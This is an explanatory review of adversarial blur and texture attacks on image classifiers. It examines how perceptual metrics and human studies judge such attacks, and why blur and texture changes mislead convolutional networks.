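
### Can a CNN's responses measure attacks on CNNs?

Using LPIPS here is somewhat circular. An adversarial attack works because a CNN responds to a picture differently from a person, and LPIPS calculates distances from a CNN's responses. Invisible noise that greatly changes those responses would get a large distance, which would overstate how visible the noise is. An attacker who searches for pictures with a small LPIPS distance might also find changes that are obvious to people but hardly affect AlexNet's responses.

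*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) gives evidence for the first problem. Its experiments take the same kind of triplet that Zhang and colleagues used, an original and two distorted versions, and add an imperceptible perturbation. People still judge the same version to be closer to the original, but the ranking produced by LPIPS and similar measures often reverses. LPIPS has this weakness because the networks it is computed from are also vulnerable to small perturbations.

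*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a human study of seven attacks, each at three strengths. How easily people noticed the changes had a correlation of 0.94 with AlexNet-based LPIPS. Two of the attacks limited their changes using a distance of this type, so they could have exploited a gap between the measure and human perception, but the correlation still held. Using this type of distance both to limit such attacks and to compare their typical visibility therefore seems to do little harm. The other five were two noise attacks and attacks based on JPEG compression, small spatial distortions and colour changes. None of them used blur or transferred a texture, so the correlation may not hold for those transformations. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found that neither SSIM nor a deep network's representation matched human perception well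 enough to define a "small" change.

It is also unclear which network to use. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also predicted human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64 across AlexNet-like networks trained in different ways. Later work by Kumar and colleagues (2022), cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023), found that the relationship can be negative, so replacing AlexNet with a stronger modern classifier might make the distance match human judgements less well. The 2023 paper avoids this problem by using no deep features. Its metric describes each pixel using linear prediction and averages the differences between the two images' descriptions. A measure like this would be a useful check on LPIPS, because it doesn't share the weaknesses of the network under attack.

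### Combining two attacks at a lower measured cost

Researchers can use a perceptual distance to compare how much damage attacks do at the same level of distortion. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) compares two attacks with complementary strengths. Additive noise can change any pixel, but only slightly. A flow attack moves each pixel's sampling point by a fraction of a pixel or a little more, so the pixel takes on values from its neighbours. Much like blur, this has a large effect at edges and none in flat areas.

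They tested both on a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 which they had trained to resist the combination, since undefended networks failed too easily to show any differences:

| Largest noise (in steps of 1/255) | Largest flow (in pixels) | Accuracy under attack | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
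| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a little flow to the noise lowered the network's accuracy by 13 points and also reduced the distance from the original image by both measures. The attack probably changes the image less, despite having more freedom, because its loss stops rewarding further changes once the network is wrong, and combining flow with noise fools the network with less of each.

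In another experiment, the attack had no limit on the changes and minimised LPIPS directly while still fooling the network. Allowing flow as well as noise reduced the final LPIPS distance by about a third. The SSIM distance, which the attack did not optimise, also fell by about a third. The LPIPS result alone would be weak evidence, because an attack can exploit faults in the measure it optimises.

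The result matters for blur because limits on single types of change can greatly underestimate an attacker who mixes them. A slight blur with a little noise might well fool a network at a lower perceptual cost than either alone, although Jordan and colleagues did not test blur. They call noise a change of "texture", but they did not transfer surface patterns. They also did not report showing the pictures to people, so they demonstrated a lower perceptual cost only as measured by LPIPS and SSIM.

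### Naturalness without an original

Guo and colleagues judged their motion-blur attack, ABBA, with BRISQUE, which, unlike all the measures so far, doesn't need the original picture. Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012) presented BRISQUE in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*.

BRISQUE works from the statistics of ordinary photographs. For each pixel, it subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings and divides by how much the brightness varies there:

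n(p) = (I(p) − μ(p)) / (σ(p) + C)

In clean photographs, the values of n follow a characteristic bell-shaped distribution, and so do the products of neighbouring values. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike and noise makes them less alike, so both shift the statistics away from their usual pattern. The pairs of neighbours also carry information about the direction of a distortion (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2011, *Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator*). A regression model, trained on pictures that people had rated, turns these statistics into a score, usually between 0 and 100, where lower is better.

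Shifting the stripes doesn't hurt the BRISQUE score, because the statistics it uses don't depend on where things are in the image. The University of Texas at Austin, where Mittal and colleagues developed the method, describes it as statistically better than PSNR and SSIM, even though both of those compare the image with the original. But because BRISQUE doesn't use the original, its score would stay just as good if an attack turned a sharp photograph of a dog into a sharp photograph of a sheep.

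Guo and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring BRISQUE to norms, PSNR and SSIM. The first is that motion blur moves the contents of a picture, so its pixels no longer line up with those of the original and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would be unfair. This is a good reason, as the stripes show. The second is that BRISQUE is widely used to measure the loss of naturalness from both noise and blur. This reason is weaker for ABBA. MathWorks, whose software includes BRISQUE, warns that a picture must contain at least one type of distortion the model was trained on. The training pictures included blurred ones, but ABBA's uneven weights can also double an outline, which ordinary blur does not do.

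Guo and colleagues varied the strength of each attack and plotted its success rate against the average BRISQUE score (lower is better) of the images that fooled the network. For the noise attacks and for Gaussian and defocus blur, the score got worse as the success rate rose, while ABBA's score stayed low throughout. When they tested transfer to other networks, TIDIM and a related noise attack had scores similar to ABBA's at low success rates and better ones at high success rates.

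Two of Guo and colleagues' observations raise doubts about the BRISQUE score because it conflicts with what people saw in the pictures. When choosing ABBA's limits, they noted that larger limits make the blur easier to see, yet the score hardly changes. They also say that TIDIM leaves obvious, unrealistic patterns, but at high success rates its transferred pictures score as more natural than ABBA's.

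The paper's four reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, also disagreed with one another. One argued that Guo and colleagues had chosen a poor attack, because motion blur is more noticeable than noise and easier to detect. The reviewer said a simple blur detector could filter out strongly blurred pictures and an ordinary deblurring program could repair slightly blurred ones, and kept this view after reading the reply. Another found that the results of every version except the per-pixel one looked natural enough to deceive an unprepared defender.

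Both reviewers may be right, since the first was mainly discussing whether people would notice the change and the second whether the pictures looked natural. Which one matters depends on whether viewers can compare the picture with the original, and they can't with a security camera image, for example. However, the first reviewer also thought many of the pictures didn't look like real motion blur, so the two directly disagree about naturalness. Settling that would take a panel of viewers, but ABBA's main text reports no such panel, and no test of whether people could still recognise the objects.

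### What people saw in the texture attacks

Texture attacks have had at least one large test with human viewers. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad and colleagues showed crowd workers an attacked picture and an unaltered one together for three seconds and asked which was realistic. They used 200 attacked pictures per attack and 598 workers in total, with at least ten judging each pair. The preference score is the share of showings in which workers chose the attacked picture, so 0.5 means they could not tell the two apart.

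| Attack | L∞ | L2, scaled by picture size | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative noise | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.506 |
| tAdv, weakest setting | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| tAdv, strongest setting | 0.315 | 0.080 | 0.406 |
| Iterative noise, enlarged | 0.21 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| Iterative noise, enlarged further | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |

(The appendix gives 0.497 for iterative noise and 0.506 for a second noise attack, while the main results have them the other way round. Both are at chance level.)

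Workers could not pick out the ordinary noise attack, but they did somewhat better than chance against all four settings of tAdv, which scored from 0.406 to 0.433, where 0.5 is chance. If we assume that a worker either spots the altered picture or guesses, workers spotted it in about 13% of trials at a score of 0.433 and about 19% at 0.406. With thousands of judgements per attack, these differences from 0.5 are very unlikely to be due to chance. The change is hard to see in three seconds, but Bhattad and colleagues are wrong to call it imperceptible.

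They also conclude that people tolerate large texture changes much better than noise of the same size. The comparison supports this only if size is measured by L∞, because the enlarged noise was about 1.5 to 3 times as large as the texture changes in L2. L2 seems to have been the better guide to what the workers saw, since the two enlarged noise attacks had similar preference scores and almost the same L2, but very different L∞. A fair test would have matched the attacks on both norms.

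Many of the pairs also seem to have shown two different scenes. Bhattad and colleagues report 600 different pairs for each attack, but matching each of the 200 attacked pictures only with its own original would have given 200. Scores also varied widely between classes. Workers preferred noise-attacked pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 75% of the time, but those of photocopiers only 27% of the time. If each picture had appeared next to its own original, both figures should have been near 50%, because the noise was barely visible. Apparently, workers often chose the more attractive subject, which would draw the average towards 50% and make every attack look more natural than it is.

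The study is therefore reasonable evidence that tAdv's pictures look fairly natural at a glance. It is weaker evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes, since workers could well have detected more of them with more time or a direct comparison with the original. It is only indirect evidence that the objects stayed recognisable, because no worker had to say what any picture showed. A picture with an unrecognisable object would probably have looked unrealistic too.

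*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) shows that it is feasible to ask people what they see in altered images. Its 184 participants looked at 1,707 handwritten digits in which an attack had changed some of the pixels. They named the digit correctly 90% of the time when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), only slightly less often than for unaltered digits, and 71% of the time when it had changed more. The attack could stay within this limit for about 97% of the digits, so most of its successes were real adversarial examples. The main results for ABBA and the user study for tAdv include no comparable figure.

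### What a sufficient evaluation would report

For a blur or texture attack, the most important number is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong and people still get right. It can't be calculated from the network's overall error rate and people's overall accuracy alone. ABBA fooled Inception-v3 on 65.6% of the test pictures. If people could name the object in 80% of the attacked pictures, the share that fooled only the network could be anywhere from 45.6% to 65.6%, depending on how many pictures both got wrong. Experimenters have to collect human answers for each picture and count the pictures that only the network gets wrong.

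The people who name the objects in the altered images should not have seen the originals, since seeing an original makes its altered version easier to recognise. They should also name objects in some unaltered images, because people make mistakes on those too. The people and the network should choose from the same broad categories, as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

Whether viewers notice a change and whether the picture looks natural should be tested separately. In the first test, viewers should see each altered picture next to its original and say which one was altered. In the second, they should rate pictures one at a time, with ordinary photographs mixed in, including some blurred by a real camera. Without those blurred photographs, raters might score motion blur lower simply because it is blur.

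These measurements should cover several attack strengths. Automatic measures are still useful because they are practical to run on every picture. An evaluation should include at least two that work differently, such as LPIPS and a distance that doesn't use deep features, and check them against human judgments of the same kind of change.

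## Why does losing edges and fine detail mislead a convolutional network?

People can name many blurred objects that a network gets wrong, so a blurred picture often still contains enough information to identify the object. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the network's errors. The network may depend on fine detail that people can do without, its training may have included only sharp pictures, or blur may change the strength of its internal responses so much that later layers process them incorrectly. The second explanation has the best support, and the other two largely describe effects of that training.

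### What blur removes

Any picture can be built up from striped patterns of different widths, directions and contrasts. The period of a pattern is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next, and its spatial frequency f is 1 divided by the period. A Gaussian blur of width s leaves the stripes where they are but multiplies their contrast by

exp(−2π²s²f²)

For a blur with s = 2 pixels, this gives:

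| Period of the stripes | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 29% |
| 20 pixels | 82% |
| 40 pixels | 95% |

Individual hairs or blades of grass therefore disappear, while the body of the animal and the patch of lawn stay.

The effect of motion blur also depends on its direction. A horizontal motion blur over 9 pixels, with equal weights, replaces each pixel with the average of 9 pixels in its row. Vertical stripes with a period of 9 pixels turn uniform grey because every average covers exactly one full cycle of light and dark. Horizontal stripes stay intact because each average runs along a single stripe. Vertical stripes with a period of 18 pixels keep 64% of their contrast. Those with a period of 6 pixels keep 22%, but with light and dark swapped, so motion blur can reverse a pattern as well as weaken or erase it.

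A sharp edge is made up of stripes of all frequencies, and the finest stripes make it steep. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation s = 2 pixels removes the finest stripes, so a jump from black to white between two neighbouring pixels becomes a ramp that rises by at most a fifth of the full range per pixel.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much fine detail and edge structure remained in 800 ImageNet photographs after filtering. A Gaussian blur of width 2 left 31% of the high-frequency energy. The brightness changes from pixel to pixel, which mark the edges, had a correlation of 0.58 with those in the original. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges by mostly averaging pixels of similar brightness, left 49% of the high-frequency energy and a correlation of 0.86. Gaussian blur therefore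 damages outlines as well as removing texture.

### From a weak edge to a wrong label

Many first-layer filters in trained networks respond to edges in a particular direction. A simple filter for vertical edges has the weights −1, 0, 1 in a row, and the same weights in a column detect horizontal edges. Training tends to produce such filters because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, and the places where they differ give more information about the object.

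A filter also responds more strongly to some frequencies than to others. The filter −1, 0, 1 responds most strongly to vertical stripes of period 4, but the Gaussian blur reduces that response to 0.7% of its original strength. The filter's response to stripes of period 20 is 31% of the original maximum before the blur and 25% after it.

In the first section, blur turned the row of pixels 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. This lowers the filter's response at the edge from 1 to 2/3. The network then typically adds a learned constant to the response and replaces negative results with zero. If the constant is −0.5, the sharp edge passes on 0.5 and the blurred one 1/6. Blur therefore reduces the filter's response by a third, but reduces what reaches the next layer by two thirds.

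Suppose a unit in that next layer detects corners by adding the outputs for a vertical and a horizontal edge and subtracting 0.6:

- Sharp picture: 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4
- Horizontal motion blur: 1/6 + 0.5 − 0.6 ≈ 0.07
- Blur in both directions: 1/6 + 1/6 − 0.6 is negative, so the output is 0

A moderate loss at the edge has become a complete loss of the corner. Real networks have many more filters, including some tuned to coarse edges that survive blur. Still, the example fits Dodge and Karam's observation that blur barely changed VGG16's first-layer responses but greatly changed those in its last convolutional layer. The network still has to give one of its labels, so if the units that support the right class stop responding, another class gets the highest score, even if little in the picture supports it.

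Zhao and Li mapped these late responses, showing where in a picture the deepest layer responds most strongly before and after a Gaussian blur with a 9-by-9-pixel kernel. After the blur, the strongest responses to the object often fade and new peaks appear elsewhere. In a second attack, they changed the pixels directly until the highest responses sank towards the average. This fooled ResNet-50 on 99.0% of the pictures, and the altered pictures looked somewhat blurred. In one example, the predicted label for a tractor changed to "manhole cover" after 12 steps.

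The maps illustrate the idea well, but they don't show that the shifted peaks cause the errors, because any change that alters the label must alter something in the late layers. The second attack can also use the network's gradients to change every pixel, so it would probably succeed even if blur worked in some other way.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) smoothed the first-layer filters of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by adding neighbouring weights to each weight, without retraining the network. A smooth filter responds little to fine stripes, so this resembles blurring the picture first. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. The trained network therefore depended on rapid changes between neighbouring weights, although the smoothing also changed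 the overall size of the weights, which could explain part of the drop.

### Do networks need detail that people can do without?

If networks depend on fine detail that people hardly use, a blur could remove that detail with little effect on human viewers. For this to work, fine detail must contain useful information about the class. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. The networks reached 50% accuracy on pictures with only high frequencies left, which looked almost blank to people. They exceeded 30% on pictures with only the lowest frequencies left, which looked like blobs of colour.

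So a network can learn from either source. But each of these networks had only one source available, so the result doesn't show what a network uses when it sees the complete picture. Wang and colleagues give eight CIFAR-10 examples in which an ordinary network had both. It correctly classified each original and the version with only high frequencies, which people can barely make out, but misclassified the version with only low frequencies, which looks nearly identical to the original. They selected these pictures to make a point, so the examples show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

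Other experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that coarse structure matters more overall. They trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on complete pictures. With a cut-off of 12 cycles per image, the low-frequency networks reached 75.2% accuracy and the high-frequency networks 10.0%, which is chance level with ten classes. Yin and colleagues got much better results from high frequencies because they filtered the test pictures too. When Wang and colleagues trained a network normally, it learned coarse patterns first and finer ones later, which raised its accuracy further. This suggests that fine detail supplements coarse structure, but a network may come to rely on that detail for many individual pictures.

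Yin and colleagues tested the link with blur more directly. They trained versions of ResNet-50 with a fixed filter in front, or with random noise added to the training pictures, and measured accuracy averaged over five severities of each blur:

| ResNet-50 trained with | Sharp | Defocus | Glass | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 76.2% | 50.2% | 41.9% | 36.6% |
| Filter that removes high frequencies | 70.8% | 58.0% | 60.0% | 41.8% |
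| Filter that removes the lowest frequencies | 75.0% | 44.1% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| Added noise | 74.3% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 36.5% |

The filter in the second row removes vertical and horizontal stripes with periods below about 10 pixels from a picture 224 pixels wide. The network in that row still classified 70.8% of sharp pictures correctly, so coarse structure alone is enough to classify most of them. It also did better than the ordinary network on all three blurs, by 5 to 18 points. The ordinary network received the same coarse structure in the blurred pictures but made less use of it.

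The third row seems to confirm this in the opposite case, since a bias towards high frequencies made blur more harmful. But by its stated width, that filter removed only about 1% of the frequency components, so such a large effect is surprising. One would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

The last row complicates the explanation. Yin and colleagues also measured how sensitive each network was to added stripes of every frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the coarsest stripes, and training with noise made it much less sensitive to fine ones. But this training raised accuracy by less than three points on defocus blur and not at all on zoom blur, which suggests that a network can learn to ignore added detail and still need the real detail that blur removes.

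### Which frequencies do people use?

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared people and networks using critical band masking, a method from hearing research. They added noise to a picture in one band of spatial frequencies at a time and increased its strength until accuracy fell to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough to lower accuracy that far, the person or network depends on that band.

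Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted 1,100 grey, low-contrast ImageNet pictures into 16 categories. The noise in the pictures covered seven frequency bands, each one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The people had unlimited time.

People were sensitive to noise in a frequency band one octave wide, meaning that its top frequency was twice its bottom one. The networks' bands were wider, ranging from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer (a ratio of 5) to 6.0 octaves for a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples (a ratio of 63). Noise at frequencies above or below the human band can therefore disturb a network without affecting people.

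Blur removes detail that people rely on as well as detail that networks need, yet people cope with it better. Subramanian and colleagues put the typical human peak at 28 to 56 cycles per image, which on their 224-pixel pictures means stripes that repeat every 4 to 8 pixels. A Gaussian blur with s = 2 leaves only 0.7% to 29% of the contrast in that band.

People can probably fall back on coarser structure when their preferred frequency band is missing. Subramanian and colleagues note that masking frequencies with noise and filtering them out give different results in humans, which makes sense because noise adds misleading evidence, while blur mostly removes evidence. The networks' bands were also centred on rather low frequencies, which doesn't fit the idea that networks use only fine detail. The difference between people and networks under blur seems to depend more on whether they can recognise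 images without their preferred frequencies than on which frequencies those are.

### Networks that have only seen sharp pictures

Networks may lack this fallback because their training has never required it. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, point out that people see blurred things all the time, because only the centre of the retina has high resolution and the eye needs time to refocus when it moves to an object at a different distance. The standard image collections, by contrast, consist almost entirely of well-focused photographs.

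To test whether this matters, Jang and Tong trained eight CNN architectures from scratch on ImageNet, three times each:

- The standard networks saw only sharp pictures.
- The weak-blur networks saw 69.4% sharp pictures. Most of the others had a Gaussian blur of 1 or 2 pixels, and a few had up to 5.
- The strong-blur networks saw widths of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often.

Jang and Tong based the proportions for weak blur on how blurred an object usually is just before someone looks at it. They estimated this from recordings of people's eye movements while walking, ordering coffee or making a sandwich. A blur of 8 pixels is severe in pictures 224 pixels wide, but they expected it to impair human recognition without preventing it entirely.

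They then showed the networks striped patterns and recorded which stripe frequency each unit responded to most. Units in the standard networks responded most to the finest stripes, those in the strong-blur networks to the coarsest, and those in the weak-blur networks to stripes in between. All three had the same architecture, so the bias toward fine detail comes at least partly from the training pictures. The first explanation is therefore at least partly a consequence of the second.

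Blur training also improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of image degradation in the extended ImageNet-C benchmark. Strong-blur networks handled defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur much better, though the only blur in their training was Gaussian. They also did better on pixel noise, but not on fog, snow or reduced contrast. These exceptions suggest that blur training did not simply make the networks better overall.

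In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, networks trained first on blurred pictures and then on gradually sharper ones learned to recognise blurred objects but later lost the ability. The networks could learn to use coarse structure, but once every picture was sharp, training no longer required them to rely on it alone. Yin and colleagues' network with the low-pass filter in effect received only blurred pictures, so its success supports the second explanation at least as much as the first.

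The blur-trained networks have a mixed record as models of human vision. Jang and Tong compared the networks' internal responses with brain scans of ten people who had viewed sharp and filtered pictures. Blur-trained networks matched the scans better in both early and later visual areas. In recordings from single neurons in monkeys, the advantage appeared only in the early areas V1 and V2, not in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to more complex shapes.

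*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that networks trained on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures came close to people in their tolerance of blur, but recognised global shape only slightly better, if at all. The networks extracted features common to sharp and blurred pictures but did not combine coarse and fine information as the human visual cortex does. A lack of blur in training may therefore explain why a network fails on blurred pictures, but adding it may not make the network see as people do. The experiments also do not show that people tolerate blur because they have experienced it, since they did not test people without that experience.

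### When the responses have the wrong scale

The third explanation starts from batch normalisation, a step in most CNNs of the ResNet generation. For each feature map, the network subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. It estimates both numbers from the training images and keeps them fixed after training.

Suppose a network normalizes a filter's responses using their mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1 on sharp pictures. A response of 4 becomes (4 − 2)/1 = 2, a clear signal. If a blur halves all the filter's responses, the 4 becomes a 2, which the network normalizes to (2 − 2)/1 = 0, the value of an average response. But the blurred responses have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and normalizing with these numbers restores the signal, since (2 − 1)/0.5 = 2. If the blur had reduced every response to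 zero, no new mean or standard deviation could have restored it. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation is therefore a way to test whether the information survived.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated the means and standard deviations in networks' batch normalization layers, leaving the learned weights unchanged. They used unlabelled ImageNet-C pictures with the same corruption at the same severity as the test pictures. ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. It reached 48.6% with batches of only eight pictures when the new statistics were combined with the old ones. Most of the 25 architectures tested improved by a similar amount. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that recalculating these statistics makes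 networks more robust to corruption.

The network regained those 11.5 points without new filters, so the information must have been present in its responses all along. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of sharp pictures correctly, and the corruptions lower that by about 37 points, so the correction recovered less than a third of the loss. That is a smaller share than Schneider and colleagues imply when they suggest that shifted means and variances can mostly explain the loss. The loss and the recovery are also averages over all 15 corruptions, only four of which are blurs. Changes in brightness or contrast are natural candidates for such a correction, and blur might respond more or less strongly.

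When Schneider and colleagues mixed all corruptions and severities together, the correction barely reduced the error rate, from 61.1% to 60.9%. This is consistent with the explanation, because each corruption shifts the network's responses differently, so a single average over all of them fits none of them.

Batch normalisation is not the cause, however. Two kinds of ResNet-50 without it did only slightly better on ImageNet-C than the uncorrected standard network, and worse than the corrected one. Their responses presumably shift too, but they have no separate statistics to update.

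Subramanian and colleagues ran into the same problem. They normally rescaled their pictures to match the brightness and contrast of the training data. When they skipped this step, only 20 of the 76 networks classified more than half the pictures correctly, even without noise, although the objects were as visible as before. This makes it more plausible that missing preprocessing inflated Zhao and Li's 95% error rate.

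More varied training data seem to reduce the shift. Schneider and colleagues compared two versions of a large ResNeXt-101, one trained only on ImageNet and one trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The correction improved the first version's corruption score from 66.6 to 56.7 (lower is better). The second version started at 51.7 and improved by only 0.1. Ordinary people's photographs are often blurred or badly lit, so the Instagram data probably included many degraded pictures. But the second version was also trained on far more pictures overall, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

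### Do transformers depend on the same detail?

Many newer vision models are transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use self-attention, a step in which each patch gathers information from all the others. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass operation, weakening high frequencies a little more with each layer. If so, losing fine detail to blur should affect transformers less than convolutional networks.

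*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) offers some evidence that convolutional networks depend on fine detail. It filtered adversarial examples and found that middle and high frequencies did most of the damage to CNNs, while low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to transformers. But this result concerns frequencies an attacker has altered, and training with noise has shown that tolerating altered detail is different from coping with its loss.

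*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) comes closer to blur, although its networks outline regions in medical images instead of naming objects. It removed high frequencies from the networks' internal feature maps. On one dataset, the measured loss was 0.6% for a transformer, 9.4% for a CNN and 10.3% for a state-space model. On another, the damage was severe for all three, so the images mattered at least as much as the architecture. The comparison included only one network of each type, so it can't establish a general rule about transformers.

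Training can also change which image frequencies a transformer responds to. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined CLIP encoders after further training on adversarial examples. The encoders' first layer, which is convolutional even in a transformer, had shifted towards low frequencies and suppressed high ones, much as smoothed filters do in a CNN.

Jang and Tong also provide the clearest result for transformers under blur. They repeated their experiment with three transformers, and training on blurred images made these more robust on ImageNet-C too. So even if self-attention favours coarse structure, these models still benefited from blur training.

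## Do convolutional networks recognise objects by texture?

Blur removes fine detail, including surface patterns, such as fur, and the contours of small parts, such as eyes and wheels. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the well-known one that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by surface pattern. When an image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, older networks usually give the texture's label, partly because the test images contain so much of that texture. But the same kinds of network still recognise most ordinary photographs after a filter has smoothed away about half of the texture.

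### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) popularised the claim that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. A bottle has no such pattern, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so that each network could in principle recognise either the object or the texture.

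A style-transfer program then combined the layout of an object photograph with the texture statistics of a texture picture. tAdv uses a classifier's gradients to push the result towards a label, but this program did not. The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category. They left 80 of these 1,280 images out of the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category.

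Ten people and four networks sorted the images into the 16 categories. The people saw each image only briefly and had neutral instructions, to click on the category they saw, with no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues then counted only the answers that matched the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
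| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

VGG-16 may have come last partly because this kind of style transfer normally measures texture with the responses of VGG-19, its close relative.

In the best-known example, ResNet-50 labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% probability. When elephant skin replaced the cat's fur, the network's top three labels were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". It gave the same three labels, in the same order, for the elephant skin alone. None of them was a kind of cat, so the cat's outline seems to have contributed very little.

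The shape bias formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the same images. It gave the texture's label for 48.4% of them, the shape's label for 11.7%, and some other label for about 40%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%.

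If the shape's label counts as correct, replacing the texture made this network misclassify 88% of the images, even though the images were not optimised to fool it. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also found a substantial fraction of the images hard to recognise, so not all of these errors are adversarial examples.

In control experiments, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' texture bias was weaker on images made by cutting textures to an object's outline than on images made by style transfer. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, had much the same bias as one trained on ImageNet.

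### How far small patches go

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet photographs, a network should be able to do it without knowing how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks and called them BagNets. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that no unit responds to a patch more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. Each patch yields some evidence for each class, and the network averages it:

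score for a class = average, over all patches, of the evidence for that class

The average doesn't depend on where the patches are. Five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

A patch of 33 by 33 pixels covers about 2% of a standard ImageNet input. With patches of this size, the BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, its top-five accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

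Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to varying degrees. Brendel and Bethge blanked out several patches of a picture, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of blanking each patch must add up to the effect of blanking them all, if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they nearly did for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks combined distant parts more. Scrambling photographs with a texture-synthesis program lowered VGG-16's top-five accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%, but the program preserves statistics of VGG's own responses, so this test favours VGG.

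BagNets often relied on local features that are not texture in the ordinary sense. They recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are small shapes, and book jackets mainly by the text on the cover. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up for the camera. BagNets therefore show that local features are nearly enough for ImageNet, but not that surface patterns alone are.

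### Cropping and the training pictures

Convolution does not seem to force a network to use texture. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two cues then differed only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

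The training method matters more. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a dog shows fur but not the dog's outline, so the outline becomes a less reliable clue. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose for the three other networks they tested.

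They then added changes that resemble natural variation in photographs:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

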